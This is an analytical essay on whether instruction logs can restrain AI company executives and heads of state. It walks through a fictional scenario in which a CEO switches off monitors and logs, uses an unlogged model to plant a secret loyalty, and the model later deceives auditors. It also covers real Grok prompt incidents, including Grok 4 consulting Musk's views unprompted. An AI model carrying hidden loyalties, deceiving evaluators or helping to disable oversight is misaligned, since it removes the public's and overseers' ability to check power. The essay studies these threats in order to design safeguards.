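A log may well expose an engineer who misuses a frontier model. The main objection to logging as a check on power is that the people who could do the most damage often control the log. They also employ its reviewers and command the AI systems that carry out their orders. Nixon kept his tapes running, but a chief executive who feared an instruction log could order engineers to switch it off.

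Suppose the officer in the earlier example, whose edit to a system prompt led an agent to disable a security alert, had been the chief executive. The executive could have had engineers pause the log on the pretext of maintenance before making the edit, then fired an auditor who asked about the pause. More subtly, the executive could have redefined what the log covers, so that edits to system prompts counted as configuration and nobody recorded them. Even if the edit came to light, the executive might stay in office. A friendly board could accept an apology, and a leader whose AI systems already controlled enough of the company, or the country, might be able to stay without the board's support and so have little reason to fear the log.

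Several AI companies give their leaders much of this freedom. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which expert reviewers graded nine companies, reports that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group and that xAI has no advisory, audit or oversight body. The institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. These findings concern safety decisions, not logs, but a body that can't stop a release probably can't stop an executive from pausing a log. Employees who object may also fear for their jobs. Mullick (2026) reports one allegation of such a firing in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*.

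### A chief executive who plants a secret loyalty

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an October 2025 AI Futures Project scenario by Alex Kastner, imagines how such a leader might succeed. It is set in 2027 at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, where copies of an AI system do most of the research. The chief executive expects the government to step in soon and doesn't want to lose control. He considers giving the company's models a secret loyalty to himself, but he lacks the technical skill and is uncomfortable asking his engineers. However, he has access to a helpful-only model that nobody monitors and whose conversations aren't recorded.

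The executive's main obstacle is a set of AI monitors that watch the development of new models and alert human staff to anything suspicious. He already holds many administrative permissions and gets the rest from a few compliant employees, under cover of a secret investigation into insider threats. With some monitors and logs switched off, copies of the helpful-only model plant the loyalty, and later models inherit it. The government then creates an oversight committee and ends his special access, but too late to make a difference. When rival companies demand an audit, the latest model is capable enough to recognise when they are testing it and deceive them.

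Logging fails at several points in this story. The executive held the conversations that would have revealed his purpose on a model exempt from logging. The company had set up its monitors to catch spies and hackers, and secondarily misaligned AI, so nobody was responsible for checking whether the chief executive's orders were proper. The employees who could have kept the logs running took orders from him, and he gave them a cover story for both the outage and the need to keep quiet about it. Outside overseers arrived only after the loyalty had spread. If someone outside the company had received a live copy of the log, they would at least have seen the outage, but they would not have learned of the private conversations, because using an unlogged model leaves no gap in the log.

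Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at between 2 and 20 percent if AI systems don't take over themselves. Someone who thought an AI takeover had a 30 percent chance would multiply those figures by 0.7, for an overall range of 1.4 to 14 percent. Including small groups would raise the range. These are one team's guesses, and its members differ by a factor of ten.

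The scenario also requires that developers can give an AI system the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. The AI Futures Project acknowledges some tension between these assumptions. One company must also have a commanding lead, and its chief executive must be willing to seize power.

The project thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a plot, and considerably more easily than it could prevent misalignment. It recommends early transparency about what happens inside AI companies, and tamper-proof oversight of all employees by the time AI systems can conceal their goals and align their successors. In a better-run company, the chief executive would hold only the permissions the job requires, and sensitive access would need several people's approval. Powerful models used internally might also have to follow the company's behaviour specification,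 so that no executive could consult an unrestricted one. Ideally, no single person or AI system would understand the entire monitoring system, though auditors would also find such a system harder to judge.

### The changes to Grok in 2025

The closest real case involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025, Grok repeatedly behaved in ways that raised questions about who had instructed it, though nobody has shown that Musk gave an improper order.

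In February, users of Musk's social network X noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said a former OpenAI employee had made the change without asking anyone and that "Elon was not involved at any point". xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working. Users caught the instruction because they could read the prompt, but the prompt didn't show who had written it, so they had only xAI's word that Musk wasn't involved.

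In May, Grok began bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* adds that xAI didn't say who made it. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, review changes more strictly, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

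Public prompts helped again in July, when users spotted a new line telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). That same week, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Many people suspected that the published prompt, which also encouraged politically incorrect claims, was the cause. xAI removed the line encouraging such claims (NPR, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*).

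But a few days later, xAI itself blamed different lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, an independent AI researcher, found that this text was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. The company updated that history by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the updates. The gap may have been an oversight, but it left the public record without the instructions xAI had blamed.

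Even a complete record might not have warned anyone. Another line xAI blamed was an instruction for Grok to reply to posts "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging, which sounds harmless. xAI identified the responsible lines by experimenting with the prompt after the harm had occurred.

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking Grok 4, which xAI released that week, for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". Nothing in the system prompt told it to consult Musk, so publishing the prompt could not explain the behaviour. Willison's best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's views because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and he thought there was a good chance this was unintended. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July and added a line to the prompt telling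 Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

If that explanation is right, there was no improper instruction for a log to record. A complete log could still have helped xAI by showing that nobody had asked for a model that deferred to its owner. There was already some evidence against a general policy of agreeing with Musk. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted in May that Grok often expressed opinions contrary to his, including on immigration.

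### The case for making prompts public

After the May incident, the AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argued that every AI company should publish its prompt, as xAI had promised to do. Editing the prompt is the easiest way to bias a chatbot. Further training can take weeks or months, which makes it a poor option for an executive acting on impulse. If the prompt is public, anyone who edits it to bias the chatbot risks immediate exposure.

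A more patient company could train the bias into its system instead, so the project also calls for companies to publish their behaviour specifications. Its short-term concern is chatbots that subtly steer people towards their owner's opinions or an advertiser's products. Its longer-term concern is whose orders a superintelligent system would follow. A specification might require the system always to obey the chief executive, or to accept business decisions only when they go through normal company procedures and are legal and ethical. Outsiders could object to the first version if they saw it in time.

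A company could publish one prompt and use another. The AI Futures Project replies that car makers could also lie about emissions and food companies about calories, but that most companies are honest about most things because regulators, investors and customers punish lies more harshly than silence. It also proposes legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers. If a chief executive told an employee to train a model to a secret specification, the employee could then report it, and the company could face securities fraud charges. Companies could black out dangerous details, such as weapons techniques, if outside experts confirmed that the hidden text contained nothing else of concern.

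This is a good argument when people still do a company's training, but in Kastner's scenario AI systems do it, and no employee ever sees the secret specification. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly distinguishes loyalties that a company writes into its specification, which public scrutiny may deal with, from hidden loyalties, which are designed to evade it. The July incident also shows that a published prompt can differ from the real one without anybody proving a lie. Attested software could verify that the two match, but publication would still not reveal what an executive privately tells the company's internal agents.

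By November 2025, only Anthropic and xAI had published system prompts for their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic keeps a public list of changes to the prompts for its website and mobile apps, but the list doesn't cover its API, and the published text has left out descriptions of the model's tools. By July 2026, Anthropic was the only one of the nine companies in the institute's index to share both a system prompt and a behaviour specification.

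Under the EU's code of practice, companies should include the system prompt in their report on each model, and xAI has signed the chapter that contains this rule. A regulator could compare the prompt in the report with the public one.

### What the chances look like when the principal can stop the log

An improper instruction leads to consequences only if the log records it, nobody alters the entry, somebody reads it, and somebody acts on it. Suppose the chances of these steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, are 0.9, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.5:

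0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.21

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show where improvements would help most.

| Change to the log | Chance of consequences |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Nobody can alter entries | 23% |
| Chance of reading rises to 0.9 | 38% |
| Chances of reading and of action both rise to 0.9 | 69% |
| The principal stops the recording | 0% |

Perfect protection against tampering adds about one percentage point here, while better readers add 17. But if the principal can stop the recording, the first number in the product is zero, which makes the whole product zero however good the other safeguards are.

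Repetition makes the difference larger. If someone gives five improper instructions and each has an independent 21 percent chance of leading to consequences, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 70 percent. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a board that ignores one improper order will probably ignore the next. For a principal who has switched off the log, the chance stays at zero however many instructions they give.

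The calculation leaves out the possibility that people notice the recording has stopped. If an outside body has a 0.9 chance of noticing and a 0.3 chance of acting on the gap alone, the chance of consequences rises from zero to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is higher than the original 0.21. The replies to the custodian objection therefore depend heavily on whether someone outside the principal's control will treat a missing record as serious.

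### How far each reply reaches

Each proposed safeguard works best against people with superiors. The table gives a judgement of how well each would work against three kinds of principal.

| Safeguard | Employee | Chief executive | Head of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside custody | Works well; another department may be enough | Works if the company must keep sending entries | Works only if another branch of government holds the log |
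| Several people must agree to stop logging | Works well | Works if some of them don't answer to the executive | Works if some belong to independent institutions |
| Alarm when records stop | Works well | Works if it reaches outsiders with power to act | Depends on the courts and legislature |
| AI that refuses or reports | Helps | Weak if the executive controls its training | Helps if the government can't retrain or replace it |
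| Rival companies as checkers | Rarely needed | Helps while rivals have similar capabilities | Weak, because a government can put pressure on them all |
| Rules in laws and contracts | Work well | Work if authorities enforce them | Slow a leader down, but may not hold |

An outside custodian can protect entries it has already received, because an executive of the company can't dismiss the custodian's staff or quietly change its copy. But if the company sends entries voluntarily, the executive can stop sending them, just as a company can decline to renew an assessor's contract. To prevent this, a law or a long contract would have to require the company to keep sending entries, including those from executives' sessions and from helpful-only models.

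Requiring several people to agree before anyone can disable the log works only if those people can refuse. Suppose three people must agree, and each would give in to an executive's improper request half the time. If they decide independently, the executive has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5³) of succeeding. If all three owe their jobs to the executive and follow one another's decisions, the chance could be close to 50 percent. Kastner's chief executive easily found a few employees who would comply. At least one of the people who must agree should therefore come from outside the company. The same rule should apply to changes in what the log covers, because otherwise an executive could leave the log running but exclude everything important from it.

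An alarm that alerted an outside body when records stopped would have been awkward for Kastner's chief executive. He could still have explained the gap by citing his investigation into spies, so it would help to require that even secret investigations be logged, with fewer people allowed to read those entries. The alarm would not detect a model that had never been connected to the log, so the company would also need the register of models described earlier.

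### AI systems that refuse or report orders

Developers could train an AI system to refuse orders that bypass the log. Some models already have similar instructions. The Future of Life Institute notes that Claude's constitution recognises only legitimate human authority and lets Claude refuse to help with illegitimate attempts to gain power, even if Anthropic asks.

A model can do little to verify independently that a log exists, because whoever controls its inputs can tell it that logging is on even when it is off. The rule would therefore be more reliable if the server software enforced it, as in the receipt check described earlier, with the model's refusal as an additional safeguard.

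An executive might also use a helpful-only model or change the training. Forethought imagines a company where engineers want ethical limits on an AI system that will replace senior staff, but managers successfully argue that such limits would harm productivity. The resulting system refuses illegal orders but will carry out unethical ones, including an order to plant a secret loyalty. Grok 4's searches are also a concern. By xAI's account, the model tried to align itself with the company without anyone telling it to, and a model with that tendency would be a poor judge of its owner's orders.

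The AI Futures Project considers a chief executive who already controls a superintelligent system and tries to change its specification. The group hopes that a well-aligned system would refuse, because its existing specification would require it to behave ethically and follow the law. That could work if the earlier training was sound and the executive had no other model to use, but such systems don't exist yet.

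An AI system that reported improper orders would help in other cases, because the report could reach a board member or regulator before the order took effect. The system would need a low rate of false alarms and a reporting channel that the executive couldn't close. Refusal and reporting are both more reliable against an ordinary employee, because the employee usually can't retrain the model.

### Rival companies as checkers

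Rival AI companies have the expertise to check one another and a commercial reason to do so thoroughly. Forethought suggests that several companies with similar capabilities could deploy AI systems that monitor each other in high-stakes settings, which would limit the harm if one company's models had secret loyalties. This is one of its arguments against merging AI development into a single national project.

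The rivals in Kastner's scenario fail because they are three to six months behind, and because the government dismisses their suspicions as envy. They would have done better to demand regular checks earlier, while their own models could still detect deception. They would also have needed records from when the executive planted the loyalty, but he had switched off logging for that period.

Rivals may also depend on one another. Willison quotes a filing in which SpaceX, the company now behind Grok, says that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. With so much at stake, Anthropic might hesitate to accuse SpaceX of wrongdoing. But SpaceX owns the machines, so it is well placed to keep the kind of second record described earlier.

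### Safeguards that no leader can remove alone

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but replies that one person can't remove some of them, because they are part of a contract or benefit other powerful people. If legislators, board members and customers all receive information from a log, they have a reason to resist losing it. Even where the leader could act alone, a coalition might be strong enough to object. Forethought also argues that adopting safeguards early and efficiently makes them harder to remove, because a leader then has to explain why a familiar, efficient safeguard must go.

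Recent experience gives some reason to doubt that a log can restrain the person who controls it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Those pledges were public and well known, and the companies drew some criticism for changing them. But a company that paused could lose its place in the market, while a log costs little, so companies would have a weaker excuse for abandoning a log. The pledges were also voluntary, whereas a chief executive couldn't repeal a law that required logs, although the authorities would have to enforce it.

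Leaders may also have selfish reasons to keep the log. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI system faithfully helping a chief executive seize power looks the same as one that is exploiting the executive and will later turn on him. An executive who switches off monitoring so that AI agents can work in secret loses a way to find out what those agents are doing.

Forethought argues more generally that self-interest should lead even powerful leaders to want rules that would restrain their rivals, because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. This argument is strongest now, because once one leader is clearly ahead, that leader will gain little from a rule that binds everyone.

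### When the principal is a head of state

A head of state can threaten the company that supplies the AI, as well as the officials who read the log. Forethought notes that governments can't change a supplier's terms of service on their own, so a contract could require logging and the supplier could enforce it technically. But a government that dislikes one company's conditions can look for a more accommodating company. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI is committed to deploying AI in the military "without ideological constraints". A legal requirement that applied to every supplier would be harder to avoid.

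Whether an AI system refuses an illegal order depends on what it was trained to do when the leader's orders conflict with the law. Forethought describes a military system trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances it obeys illegal orders. Forethought would rather divide control. Major orders to military AI would need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto, and no one person would command enough of these systems to stage a coup. The log would then also show who approved or refused each major order. This is stronger than a log alone because an order without the required approvals would not take effect.

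For a head of state, the outside custodians would be the judges and legislators discussed earlier. In an emergency, a leader might suspend the log on grounds of national security. A law could require hashing to continue even while nobody could read the text, and end the suspension after a week unless the legislature voted to extend it. Neither rule would stop a leader who already controlled the legislature and could ignore the courts.
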